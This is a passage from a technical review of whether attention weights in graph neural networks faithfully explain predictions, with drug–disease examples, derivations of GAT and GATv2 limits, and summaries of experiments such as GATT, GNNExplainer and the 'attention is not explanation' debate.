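The weighted sum also loses the number of neighbours. Suppose two drugs have the same embedding, but one has a single target and a single enzyme, while the other has ten targets with the same embedding as that target and ten enzymes with the same embedding as that enzyme. Ignoring self-edges, each weight for the second drug is a tenth of its counterpart for the first, so the sums are identical. Zhang and Xie (2019), in *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation*, proved that this happens with any attention function that ends in softmax. *Graph Inductive Biases in Transformers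 without Message Passing* (2023) compares attention to taking a mean, and multiplies the result by a factor that depends on the number of neighbours.

Zhang and Xie's repairs restore the count in similar ways. One of them raised GAT's accuracy at detecting whether a node belongs to a triangle from 78.4% to 91.3%. But a repair can change what the weights mean. The simplest one multiplies each message by its weight plus 1, so edges with weights of 0.5 and 0.01 have multipliers of 1.5 and 1.01. The first weight is 50 times the second, but the first multiplier is only about 1.5 times the second.

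### Weight times message

A neighbour adds its weight times its message to the receiving node. An edge with half the weight of another therefore contributes twice as much if its message is four times as long. For example, a weight of 0.3 on a message of length 2 adds a vector of length 0.6, while a weight of 0.6 on a message of length 0.5 adds one of length 0.3.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a language model built on the Transformer, and recorded both the attention weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors they multiplied. BERT put very large weights on the separator, a marker between passages, but the separator's vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, so the two largely cancelled. This suggests that BERT puts unneeded weight on the separator,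 since softmax weights must sum to one and the excess has to go somewhere.

Vectors were also shorter for more common words (a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length), but the weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). A graph model could likewise learn a short vector for an enzyme such as CYP3A4, which has edges to many drugs. Those edges would then look important in a plot of weights even though they passed on little information.

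Multiplying the weight by the message's length is an improvement, but it ignores the message's direction. Messages of (2, 0) and (−2, 0), each with a weight of 0.3, both score 0.6, yet their weighted sum is zero. Jiang and colleagues warn that the contributions of meta-paths can cancel in the same way when the model combines them. They therefore score each meta-path before that step, or hide one meta-path while leaving the others in place.

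Direction matters again in the decoder. Suppose a drug's final embedding is just the weighted sum of its messages, with no nonlinear function afterwards. A DistMult score then splits exactly into one share per edge:

share of edge j = αⱼ · (mⱼ₁r₁q₁ + mⱼ₂r₂q₂ + …),

where mⱼ is the message, r the relation's list and q the disease's embedding. The table uses the disease and the two relation lists from the DistMult example in the first section, with three invented messages.

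| Edge | Weight | Message | Share of "treats" score | Share of "contraindicated" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.6 | (2, −1, −1) | 0 | −3.3 |
| second | 0.3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.45 | −0.075 |
| third | 0.1 | (−1, −2, 0) | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The first edge has the largest weight and the longest message, yet it adds nothing to the "treats" score. The third edge counts against the prediction, but its attention weight cannot show this because softmax produces only positive numbers. The weights are also the same for both relations, even though the first edge dominates the other relation's score.

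### Different weights, same output

If three neighbours send the numbers 1, 2 and 3 as messages, the weights (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the weights (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) and three equal weights all give an output of 2. The middle neighbour could have almost any weight without changing the output.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that if a node receives n messages of d numbers each, and n is larger than d + 1, infinitely many sets of positive weights that sum to 1 give exactly the same output. Their proof concerns Transformers, but a graph attention layer computes the same kind of weighted sum. For a drug with 100 neighbours and messages of 32 numbers, the weights could shift in at least 100 − 32 − 1 = 67 independent directions without changing the output.

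*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts only weights that the model could actually compute from its scores, which in effect excludes many of these alternatives as hypothetical. The restriction seems fair, and it probably matters even more for GAT, where a single list *a* sets the scores at every node, so a change that preserves one drug's output would usually alter others. Brunner and colleagues' result still means that a unique set of weights for a node's many neighbours cannot be recovered from its output.

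One proposed correction removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the example with three neighbours, all three sets of weights reduce to (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). The corrected weights are unique, but they no longer sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative. In BERT, where each head has 64 dimensions, the corrected and raw weights were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and their correlation fell as the texts got longer. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers another correction, which keeps the weights a probability distribution.

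### One ranking for every drug

GAT has a more surprising limit, which Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, derived from its scoring formula. The learned list a has one half that multiplies the receiver's transformed embedding and one half that multiplies the neighbour's. If a₁ and a₂ are those halves, the score is

eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(a₁ · Whᵢ + a₂ · Whⱼ) = LeakyReLU(uᵢ + vⱼ).

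The value of u depends only on the receiver i, and v only on the neighbour j, so u is the same for all of a receiver's neighbours. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so for every receiver, the neighbour with the larger v gets the larger weight. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

In the previous section's GAT example, the serotonin transporter has v = 1.5 and CYP2D6 has v = 0.5. In that head, the transporter gets more weight than CYP2D6 for every drug with edges to both proteins, and the drug affects only the size of the gap. Because LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers, a difference of 1 in v becomes a difference of between 0.2 and 1 in the score. The transporter's weight is therefore between 1.22 and 2.72 times that of CYP2D6. Without LeakyReLU, the ratio would be 2.72 for every drug, because adding a constant to all the scores does not change the softmax output, as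 *Convolution, attention and structure embedding* (2019) points out.

GAT ranks a drug's neighbouring proteins using the proteins alone, which undermines a common reading of its weights as findings about the drug. If the transporter is fluvoxamine's top-ranked neighbour, for example, that ranking does not depend on fluvoxamine. A simple check is to see whether the order ever changes across unrelated drugs that share the same proteins.

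The same derivation partly explains why switching off neighbours is difficult. Fluvoxamine has v = 1 in the example, so it gives itself more weight than it gives CYP2D6. CYP2D6 must therefore give fluvoxamine more weight than it gives itself. Within one head, two connected nodes can never both give themselves more weight than they give each other. Mustafa and Burkholz make a related argument for GATv2, which can avoid this conflict but needs large parameters to do so.

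Several heads loosen the restriction, since each head has its own ranking. Suppose two drugs share proteins A and B, and one head ranks A higher while another ranks B higher, each by a difference of 1 in v. If the first drug makes the two weights as unequal as possible in the first head and as nearly equal as possible in the second, A's average weight is 0.59. If the second drug does the reverse, A's average weight is 0.41. A figure that averages over heads can therefore show different rankings for different drugs, even though no single head does.

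Brody and colleagues built a test of the restriction. It has two rows of k nodes, with every node in one row linked to every node in the other. Each node in the bottom row has a letter and a number, and each node in the top row has only a letter. For each top node, the model must find the number that goes with its letter. GAT with one head could not fit even the training data. With eight heads, it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs.

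### What relations and GATv2 change

Giving each relation its own parameters removes part of the restriction. In the additive version of R-GAT, the score under relation r is LeakyReLU(qᵢ + kⱼ), where q and k both depend on r. The scores of shared targets still fall in the same order for every drug, and so do those of shared enzymes. But whether a target scores higher than an enzyme can differ between drugs, because each drug has a separate q for each relation.

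Suppose one protein has k = 1 as a target, another has k = 0.5 as an enzyme, and each score is q + k. For a drug with q = 1 for targets and q = 0 for enzymes, the scores are 2 and 0.5. For a drug with q = 0 for targets and q = 1 for enzymes, they are 1 and 1.5, so the enzyme ranks higher. This comparison requires a joint softmax.

How the database defines its relations therefore affects how the model can score edges. A protein may be one drug's target and break down another drug. If the graph records these as separate relations, R-GAT can score the two edges differently. PrimeKG merges them into one drug–protein relation, so the fixed ranking applies across all of a drug's proteins.

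*Are we really making much progress?* adds a relation embedding to a shared score in Simple-HGN, but this helps less. The added term does not depend on the drug, so combinations of relation and neighbour still rank in the same order for every drug. HAN's attention inside a meta-path has the same additive form as GAT's and the same limit.

GATv2 changes the order of operations:

e = a · LeakyReLU(W[hᵢ ‖ hⱼ])

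The model now applies LeakyReLU to a list of numbers that each mix the receiver and the neighbour, before combining them into a score. Suppose embeddings are single numbers and W produces the list (hᵢ − hⱼ, hⱼ − hᵢ). With a = (−1, −1), the score is −0.8 times the distance between the two embeddings. If protein A has embedding 1 and protein B has −1, their weights are 0.83 and 0.17 for a drug with embedding 1. The weights swap for a drug with embedding −1, which is not possible with a single GAT head.

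Brody and colleagues proved that GATv2 can give any chosen neighbour the highest weight for any receiver. On their matching test, it reached 100% accuracy with one head, even for k = 100. It also lost accuracy more slowly than GAT when they added random false edges to two real graphs. Dot-product scores, as in HGT and the other version of R-GAT, also let the ranking of neighbours vary with the receiver, but Brody and colleagues showed that these scores are strictly less expressive than GATv2's.

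More flexible weights are not necessarily more useful. On a link-prediction benchmark made from a citation network, the mean reciprocal rank (an accuracy measure that is higher when the true link is nearer the top of the list) was 80.3 for GATv2 and 79.8 for GAT, each with one head, and 80.4 for GraphSAGE, which has no attention. Brody and colleagues say that GAT is sufficient when a problem has one global ranking of influential nodes. Some biomedical tasks may have such a ranking, but it would be a poor explanation of why one drug differs from another.

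### The same weights for every pair

In GATv2, the weights around a node can depend on that node but not on the prediction. A standard encoder computes every embedding before the decoder scores any pair, so the weights around OCD are the same whether the decoder then scores fluvoxamine, ibuprofen or a drug that makes OCD worse.

A figure for the pair fluvoxamine–OCD would thus combine two sets of weights. The OCD weights appear in the figure for every drug scored against OCD, and the fluvoxamine weights appear in the figure for every disease scored against fluvoxamine. If a model scores 1,000 drugs against OCD, the OCD weights are the same for all of them, so they cannot explain why the best candidate scores higher than the worst.

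LaGAT, which stands for link-aware graph attention network, addresses this for pairs of drugs. To process drug u in the pair (u, v), the model takes a sample of u's neighbours and weights each neighbour j by its similarity to the other drug:

αⱼ = zᵥ · zⱼ,

where z denotes an embedding. It adds up the weighted neighbour embeddings and passes the sum through a small neural network to get a new embedding for u. Then it does the same for v, with u's embedding as the query, and scores the pair from the results.

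Suppose midazolam, a sedative, has two neighbours, the enzyme CYP3A4 with embedding (1, 0) and a receptor for the signalling molecule GABA with embedding (0, 1). Their weights are 2 and 0.5 if midazolam's partner is cyclosporine, with embedding (2, 0.5), but 0.5 and 2 if its partner is amobarbital, with embedding (0.5, 2). The published algorithm has no softmax, so its weights need not sum to 1 and can be negative.

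Hong and colleagues tested LaGAT on 86 types of drug–drug interaction from DrugBank. It reached an accuracy of 96.0%, compared with 91.7% for both GAT and a version of GAT with all weights equal. They suggest that GAT may default to nearly equal weights when the useful neighbours vary between drug pairs. This is plausible, but equal accuracy does not establish it, because very unequal weights could have performed just as well.

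Their case study used the same three drugs. Midazolam's three top-weighted neighbours when paired with cyclosporine were all different from its top three when paired with amobarbital. With cyclosporine, the model predicted a raised drug concentration in the blood, and the highest-weighted shared neighbour was CYP3A4, which metabolises both drugs. With amobarbital, it predicted more severe adverse effects, and the highest-weighted shared neighbour was the drug category "psycholeptics". Both results make sense, but two hand-picked pairs are little evidence that the weights usually make sense.

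LaGAT's weights depend on the drug pair but not on the type of interaction, because the query is the partner drug alone. All 86 scores for a pair therefore use the same weights, which cannot explain why the model scored a raised concentration above more severe adverse effects. A drug–disease version built the same way would use identical weights for "treats" and "contraindicated".

A link-aware model would also take more computation to run. It has to repeat its neighbourhood calculation for each drug-disease pair it scores, and PrimeKG has roughly 136 million possible pairs, whereas a standard encoder needs only one embedding for each of the 25,037 drugs and diseases.

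### One meta-path weight for the whole dataset

HAN's meta-path weights are even less specific, since the whole dataset shares one set of them. A drug that shares no target with any other drug has only itself as a neighbour under the shared-target meta-path, so the resulting embedding contains only the drug's own features. If that meta-path has a weight of 0.7, HAN still multiplies the embedding by 0.7. The weight therefore doesn't mean that shared targets account for 70% of the prediction for that drug, since it has none.

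*Bi-Level Attention Graph Neural Networks* (2023) criticises HAN for not comparing relations locally. A model can make this comparison by skipping the average and applying softmax at each node, as in a formula for relations in *Simple and Efficient Heterogeneous Temporal Graph Neural Network* (2025). The resulting weights can be specific to one drug, but they are still the same for every disease the model scores that drug against, unless the model also uses a link-aware query.

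### Exact contributions from an additive encoder

A model could combine GATv2's scoring, LaGAT's query and separate relation weights for each node. Its weights would vary with the drug and with the pair, but they would still multiply messages of different lengths and directions, so getting exact contributions would require a different kind of encoder.

In *Ex-GraphRAG*, Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026) built an encoder for a system that retrieves part of a knowledge graph to help a language model answer a question. The encoder applies a learned function to each node's features separately, scales the result according to the node's distance from the others, and adds up the results. A node's importance is its term in that sum. In a GAT with several layers, however, the messages mix repeatedly, and no formula separates the nodes' contributions.

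They tested it on questions about a biomedical knowledge graph. With small retrieved graphs, the language model's first answer was right for 28.5% of questions, compared with 29.7% with a GAT encoder. With larger graphs, the figures were 29.3% and 28.2%, but GIN, an encoder without attention, reached 34.1%. The method that gives exact contributions was therefore about as accurate as GAT, but 4.8 percentage points less accurate than GIN, the best alternative, on the larger graphs.

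When Kor Sade and colleagues then kept only the 25 nodes with the largest contributions, accuracy on the larger graphs fell from 29.3% to 21.2%. They attribute the drop to the loss of low-scoring nodes, such as drug classes and pathway identifiers, that connect the high-scoring ones. Those nodes were also removed from the text given to the language model, which may explain part of the drop. Either way, the final answers depended on nodes that contributed little to the encoder's output.

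## Experiments that change edges or weights in a trained model

Formulas can show that an attention weight might mislead, but finding out how often this happens in practice requires experiments. Researchers change weights or edges in a trained model and measure how much the output changes. Many of these tests come from a dispute about text-processing models.

### Other weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that compute an embedding for each word of a text and predict from an attention-weighted sum of those embeddings. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions, so each word's embedding also contains information about the words around it. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and replacing them with very different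 weights should change the prediction.

The attention weights were compared with two other measures of each word's importance. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as the word's input changes, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. On film reviews, the average Kendall rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, and between attention and leave-one-out it was about 0.30. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

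Jain and Wallace suspected that this happened because the BiLSTM mixes information across words. Each attention weight applies to an embedding that contains information from many words, but figures show the weight on a single word. Graph networks with several layers similarly mix information from many nodes into their messages.

Two experiments tested whether different weights change the prediction. The first shuffled each text's weights 100 times at random. The second searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the model's output stayed at 0.01. Shuffling that review's weights typically moved the output by only 0.006.

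For many texts, the attention weights could be replaced without changing the output. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeated the experiment on clinical notes and found predictions unchanged in a clear majority of cases.

These results are the experimental counterpart of Brunner and colleagues' proof that many sets of weights can give the same output. One set of weights therefore can't be treated as the only possible explanation of a prediction. The results don't show that the model's own weights were wrong, and Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth either.

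### Stricter conditions

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched separately for each text and bypassed the part of the model that computes attention, so perhaps no trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides *an* explanation, and that finding a second one does not make the first false. They proposed four tests, which appear below with the two earlier ones.

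| Test | What researchers do | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | reassign a text's weights at random | whether it matters which word gets which weight |
| Search | look for very different weights that keep the output | whether the output fits only one set of weights |
| Equal weights | retrain with all weights equal | whether the task needs learned attention |
| New seeds | retrain with other random choices | how much the weights vary by chance |
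| Transfer | give the weights to a simpler model that sees each word alone | whether the weights are useful outside the original model |
| Trained adversary | train a second model to match the predictions with different weights | whether a real model can produce the alternatives |

Using equal attention weights instead of learned ones lowered the F-score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news datasets because finding alternative weights proves little if a model doesn't need learned attention. By the same standard, the plain GAT in Hong and colleagues' drug–drug interaction experiments is poorly suited to interpreting attention weights, since a version with equal weights was just as accurate.

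Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different seeds and found that the attention weights barely changed for sentences from film reviews but changed a great deal for patients without diabetes. The alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found are therefore less surprising for those patients. The variation also means that a figure showing attention weights from a single run is partly arbitrary, and this concern applies to meta-path attention too.

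The transfer test results favoured attention on longer film reviews. The simple model scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a trained adversary. The adversary made good predictions itself, but its weights were nearly useless as a guide to the words. On the anaemia task, however, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original model's.

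Wiegreffe and Pinter could train adversaries even under the stricter conditions. On the longer film reviews, one adversary matched the original model's F-score of 0.906, while its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. They concluded that this result should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention more cautious.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The transfer test is good evidence that learned weights identify words that matter for the task, but the original model may not depend on those words. Deleting words tests that dependence more directly. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith did this in 2019 and recorded how soon the model's decision flipped. Rankings that combined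 attention with its gradient predicted importance better than attention alone. This makes sense because the gradient reflects the length and direction of what the weight multiplies.

### The computation tree

Graph researchers have often used attention as a simple baseline for explaining predictions, averaging each edge's weight over all layers and heads. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that this averaging is why attention explains predictions poorly. Their alternative, GATT, traces each weight through the layers to the node whose prediction is being explained.

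GATT starts from the computation tree, which unrolls the layers into a diagram. In the toy graph, the root of fluvoxamine's tree is fluvoxamine after the second layer. The next level down holds the nodes that send it messages in that layer, which are the serotonin transporter, CYP2D6 and, through its self-edge, fluvoxamine. The level below that holds the nodes that sent messages to each of these three nodes in the first layer, which makes ten nodes in all, with several repeats.

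The same edge can appear more than once. The edge from the transporter to fluvoxamine appears in the second layer, where it leads directly to the root, and in the first layer, where fluvoxamine's self-edge follows it. The edge from OCD to the transporter appears only in the first layer, and the edge between paroxetine and OCD does not appear.

GATT multiplies each appearance's weight by all the weights between it and the root, and then adds up the appearances. Shin and colleagues give an example with two nodes numbered 40 and 27, where 27 is the target. The edge from 40 to 27 has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer and 0.9 in the first. The first-layer message has to pass through node 27's self-edge, which also has a weight of 0.25, so the score is

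0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475.

Averaging the edge's weights over the two layers would give (0.25 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.575. This is close to its GATT score of 0.475, but the two methods can rank edges differently. Suppose another edge, from node 70 to node 40, has a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Its average is 0.9, so averaging ranks it above the first edge. But its second-layer weight only affects node 40's final embedding, which isn't used in the prediction for node 27. Its first-layer message reaches node 27 through a weight of 0.25, so its GATT score is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, less than half the first edge's score.

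For a model with L layers, the general formula for the edge from i to j and the target v is

score = Σₘ [A(L) ⋯ A(m+1)]ᵥⱼ · A(m)ⱼᵢ.

A(m) is the matrix of attention weights in layer m, where m runs from 1 to L. The product in brackets sums over all routes from j to the target v through the later layers. No layers follow layer L, so only edges that end at v count there.

Since the weights around each node sum to 1, the GATT scores for each layer also sum to 1 across all edges, including self-edges. GATT corrects for where an edge is in the calculation, but it still does not account for the messages. Because its scores are always positive, it also cannot show that an edge counted against a prediction.

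### Lowering one edge's score

To test faithfulness, Shin and colleagues took 100 target nodes from each of seven graphs (four citation networks and three networks of university web pages). For each node, they set one edge's attention score to zero before the softmax, ran the model again, and recorded how much its confidence in the predicted class fell and whether the predicted class changed. They repeated this for every edge that could affect the node, then compared the results with the edges' GATT scores.

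Setting an edge's score to zero changes its weight but does not remove the edge. In the earlier GAT example, the transporter, CYP2D6 and fluvoxamine's self-edge had scores of 2, 1 and 1.5. Setting the transporter's score to zero would lower its weight from 0.506 to 0.122 and raise the other two weights. If an edge's score starts out negative, setting it to zero would increase its weight.

These results are for two-layer models on Cora, one of the citation networks. SuperGAT is a graph attention network that also learns to predict which edges exist, and it has two versions.

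| Model | Correlation with confidence drop: GATT | Layer average | AUROC for a changed prediction: GATT | Layer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.847 | 0.176 | 0.976 | 0.725 |
| GATv2 | 0.104 | 0.012 | 0.962 | 0.623 |
| SuperGAT, mixed score | 0.135 | 0.021 | 0.981 | 0.579 |
| SuperGAT, dot product | 0.166 | 0.033 | 0.982 | 0.569 |

For GAT, following the weights through the tree, as GATT does, makes a large difference to the correlation with the confidence drop, so averaging the weights clearly understates how informative they are. In the other three models, the correlation is weak even for GATT. Accuracy does not explain this gap between models, since GATv2 classified 82.9% of Cora's test nodes correctly and GAT 82.0%.

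Shin and colleagues attribute GATv2's weaker results to its more flexible attention, and think GAT's weights are more predictable because its ranking of neighbours is fixed. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (Magister and Liò, 2026) uses GAT's kind of attention because a global ranking is easier to interpret. The trade-off for drug repurposing is that GAT's weights track its output best in these tests, but within a single head they cannot rank shared proteins differently for different drugs.

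The high AUROC in all four models is probably less impressive than it looks, because most edges in a computation tree are far from the target and can hardly change its predicted class, and GATT gives most of them tiny scores. Computing GATT with equal weights instead of the learned ones would show how much of the result comes from the shape of the tree alone, but this control is missing.

A simpler variant of GATT adds up the attention weights from all appearances of an edge without multiplying them along each path. On Cora, its correlation was 0.771 for the two-layer GAT, compared with 0.176 for averaging the weights across layers. With three layers, the variant's correlation fell to 0.639, while full GATT reached 0.862, so the multiplication seems to matter more in deeper models.

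A few influential edges can also produce a high Pearson correlation. On Arxiv, a larger citation network, GATT's Pearson correlation for the two-layer GAT was 0.779, but the rank correlation was only 0.259. GATT identified the most influential edges but ranked the rest much less reliably, so the difference between tenth and thirtieth place in a figure would mean little.

The number of heads can also affect the correlation. Shin and colleagues averaged the weights over heads before applying GATT. When they went from one head to eight, the correlation stayed at 0.85 for the two-layer GAT on Cora but fell from 0.85 to 0.60 for the three-layer GAT on Pubmed, another citation network.

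### Graphs with a planted answer

In a synthetic graph, researchers can decide in advance which edges determine a label. The Infection benchmark is a random graph of 5,000 nodes, a few of which are infected. The model predicts how far each healthy node is from the nearest infected one, and the correct explanation is the path between them. BA-Shapes attaches 80 house-shaped groups of nodes to a random graph. The model classifies each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside the houses, and the edges of the house count as the explanation.

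Shin and colleagues measured how well each method's scores separated the planted edges from the rest, using AUROC and three-layer models:

| Method | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 | BA-Shapes, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.998 | 0.863 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Layer average | 0.879 | 0.472 | 0.798 | 0.788 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 0.824 | 0.771 | 0.956 | 0.963 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.927 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.932 |
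| FastDnX | 0.657 | 0.506 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Random scores | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

A method's rank on one synthetic graph appears to be a poor predictor of its rank on another. GATT ranked first on Infection with both models. FastDnX, which trains a simpler model to imitate the original and then explains the simpler model, ranked first on BA-Shapes but did no better than chance on Infection with GATv2.

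On Infection, GATv2 classified 99.9% of test nodes correctly, against 92.7% for GAT. To recognise a node three steps from the nearest infected one, a three-layer model needs information that can reach the node only along the planted path. GATv2 must therefore have used the planted edges, at least for such nodes, yet these edges ranked slightly below random ones by layer-averaged weight. Since the model had learned the task, the fault was in the explanation.

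BA-Shapes is harder to interpret. A model may be able to identify a node's position from only part of the house, in which case a faithful explanation would omit the rest of the house's edges and receive a lower score. Shin and colleagues noticed that GATT emphasised the edges nearest the target even within a house.

Drug repurposing has no equivalent of the planted path. "Fluvoxamine treats OCD" is a clinical fact rather than a label generated from the graph's edges by a rule, so a model can predict it correctly from the mechanism, from shared enzymes or from both. Success on Infection therefore shows that a method can recover a path the model needed, but not that a model trained on PrimeKG needs the mechanism.

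### What typed edges would add

Each of these graphs has only one edge type. GATT seems to have no published version for typed edges, although Shin and colleagues name drug–target interaction as a possible use.

The first difficulty is how the model normalizes its attention weights. *Detecting Logic Vulnerabilities Across the Contract and Device Layers of Blockchain-Enabled IoT* (2026), a paper on software security, uses a typical layer with a separate softmax for each relation. The weights around a node therefore sum to the number of relations present there. If every node had four relations in a two-layer model, GATT's scores would sum to 16 for the first layer and 4 for the last, instead of 1 for each. Distant edges would gain importance because the model normalizes each relation separately.

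Messages are the larger difficulty, because relation-specific matrices can transform them differently on two paths of equal length. Suppose a model uses a joint softmax, each relation multiplies a one-number message by a constant, and both starting nodes have an embedding of 1:

| Path to fluvoxamine | Attention weights | Relation multipliers | GATT's product | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
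| OCD, transporter | 0.4, 0.5 | 2, 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| paroxetine, CYP2D6 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

GATT would rank the enzyme path first, although the transporter path contributes six times as much to the score. A path with a negative multiplier could lower the score and still have a positive GATT value.

The mathematics for including the messages already exists. He, Mishne and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, analysed networks that add up messages without attention. If such a network has no nonlinear functions, the contribution of an edge in one layer is a product of three factors:

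(effect of the receiver on the output) × (effect of the sender on the receiver) × (sender's embedding).

Within a layer, these contributions add up exactly to the output, and some can be negative. Deleting an edge in only that layer changes the output by exactly that edge's contribution.

A typed attention network would fit this formula if one held its attention weights fixed, as Jain and Wallace did for their gradients, and ignored its nonlinear functions. The middle factor would be the attention weight times the relation's matrix. With a DistMult decoder, the first factor would also include the disease's embedding and the vector for "treats" or "contraindicated". The result would be specific to one drug, one disease and one relation, whereas GATT's scores for fluvoxamine are the same whichever disease the model scores it against. However, holding the weights fixed ignores how a change to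 an embedding alters the attention scores.

### Learning which edges to keep

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) learns a new set of numbers for each prediction instead of using attention weights. Ying and colleagues objected that attention weights are the same for every prediction, although an edge may be essential for one node and irrelevant to another. GATT partly addresses this objection by multiplying the same weights differently for each target.

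It is a post-hoc explainer, so it leaves the trained model unchanged. It gives each edge in the computation graph a mask value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the edge by that value. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask to minimise

−log P(original prediction | masked graph) + a · (sum of mask values) + b · (entropy of the mask).

The first term keeps the model confident in its original prediction, and the second removes edges that the prediction doesn't need. Entropy is highest at a mask value of 0.5, so the third term pushes values towards 0 or 1. The method then discards edges with low values and presents the rest as the explanation. It can learn a similar mask for node features. For typed graphs, Ying and colleagues specify a mask with separate entries for each edge type.

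He and colleagues found that in a linear network with one layer, the best GNNExplainer mask keeps exactly the edges that contribute positively to the score. In the DistMult example with three messages, the edges contributed 0, 0.45 and −0.3 to the "treats" score. GNNExplainer would keep the second edge and drop the third. Its size penalty would also remove the first, so the figure would not distinguish an edge that lowers the score from one that has no effect. For larger networks, they proved that the mask follows the sign of the gradient if that sign is the same for all mask values, which they report happens surprisingly often.

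GNNExplainer's separate optimisation is slow. In Shin and colleagues' comparison on the Arxiv dataset, GNNExplainer took 8 hours and 18 minutes to explain 10,000 nodes, while GATT took about 15 minutes and a plain gradient method about 4.

Whether an edge mask matches a curated drug mechanism is a separate question from whether it preserves the prediction.

### Graphs the model has never seen

Deletion tests assume that a model's output drops because the model has lost useful information, but it may also drop because the edited graph is unlike the training data. If a test keeps only the five highest-ranked edges of a drug with hundreds of neighbours, the model has to score a drug unlike any in the training data, and the result may depend more on how it handles nearly isolated drugs than on those five edges. Learned masks raise the same concern because they can scale an edge to, for example,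 0.4 of its normal strength, and the training graph contained no such edges.

The effect of deleting an edge can be uneven when each edge type has its own softmax. Deleting a drug's only target edge removes a message with a weight of 1, and nothing replaces it. Deleting one of 30 enzyme edges redistributes its weight among the other 29. A larger drop after deleting the target edge could therefore come from how the database groups its edges.

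Shin and colleagues lowered attention scores instead of deleting edges partly to avoid this problem. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) proposed fine-tuning the model on graphs with the edges already removed and then measuring how much performance it loses. Because the model has adapted to graphs with fewer edges, any remaining loss is better evidence that the removed edges were informative. But the test no longer shows whether the original model relied on those edges. If CYP2D6 and the transporter provide the same information about fluvoxamine, a model that relied on CYP2D6 can learn to use the transporter instead. Its performance recovers, and the enzyme edge looks unimportant even though the original model depended on it.

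Another remedy is to replace a message instead of removing its edge. GraphMask, a post-hoc explainer, learns for each layer which messages it can swap for a fixed learned vector without changing the prediction. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) reviews this and other approaches and notes that faithfulness scores depend on the removal method. It also cites work from 2026 in which researchers constructed explanations that scored well but did not explain the model.

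*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) points out that insertion tests, which keep only the explanation, can also reward explanations for including many redundant edges, since a large enough piece of the graph will usually preserve the prediction. Its main evaluation therefore compares explanations with human annotations. This avoids running the model on unfamiliar graphs, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, because the model may not have used the edges that people consider relevant.

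Heterogeneous graphs have had less testing, partly because many explainers do not support them. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) had to convert two typed graphs into untyped ones, with node types as features, to run all the competing methods. This comparison cannot show how an explainer handles relation-specific messages.

Jiang and colleagues tested explainers on HAN, using a typed graph of academic papers. Their deletion score is higher when removing the explanation disrupts more predictions. GNNExplainer scored 2.6 and random masks over the same edges and features scored 3.0, a difference well within the variation between runs. So on this graph, the edges and features that GNNExplainer marked as important were no more necessary to HAN's predictions than randomly chosen ones. Removing the edges selected by GNNShap, another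 post-hoc explainer, scored 10.4, compared with 2.2 for removing random edges.

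## Do weights on relations and meta-paths hold up across training runs?

Training starts from random parameter values, so a different seed produces a different model. For example, one run of HAN might give the meta-path "drugs that share a target" a weight of 0.7, while an equally accurate second run might give it 0.3. A researcher who trained the model only once would report just one of these weights, depending on the seed.

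*Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* describes 50 retrainings of P-NET, a network whose nodes stand for genes and pathways. The importance scores differed between runs of similar accuracy. The paper argues that every random seed's scores are equally plausible, because the seed has no meaning and is not something to tune. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that random starting weights tended to cause the largest differences between the explanations of equally accurate models.

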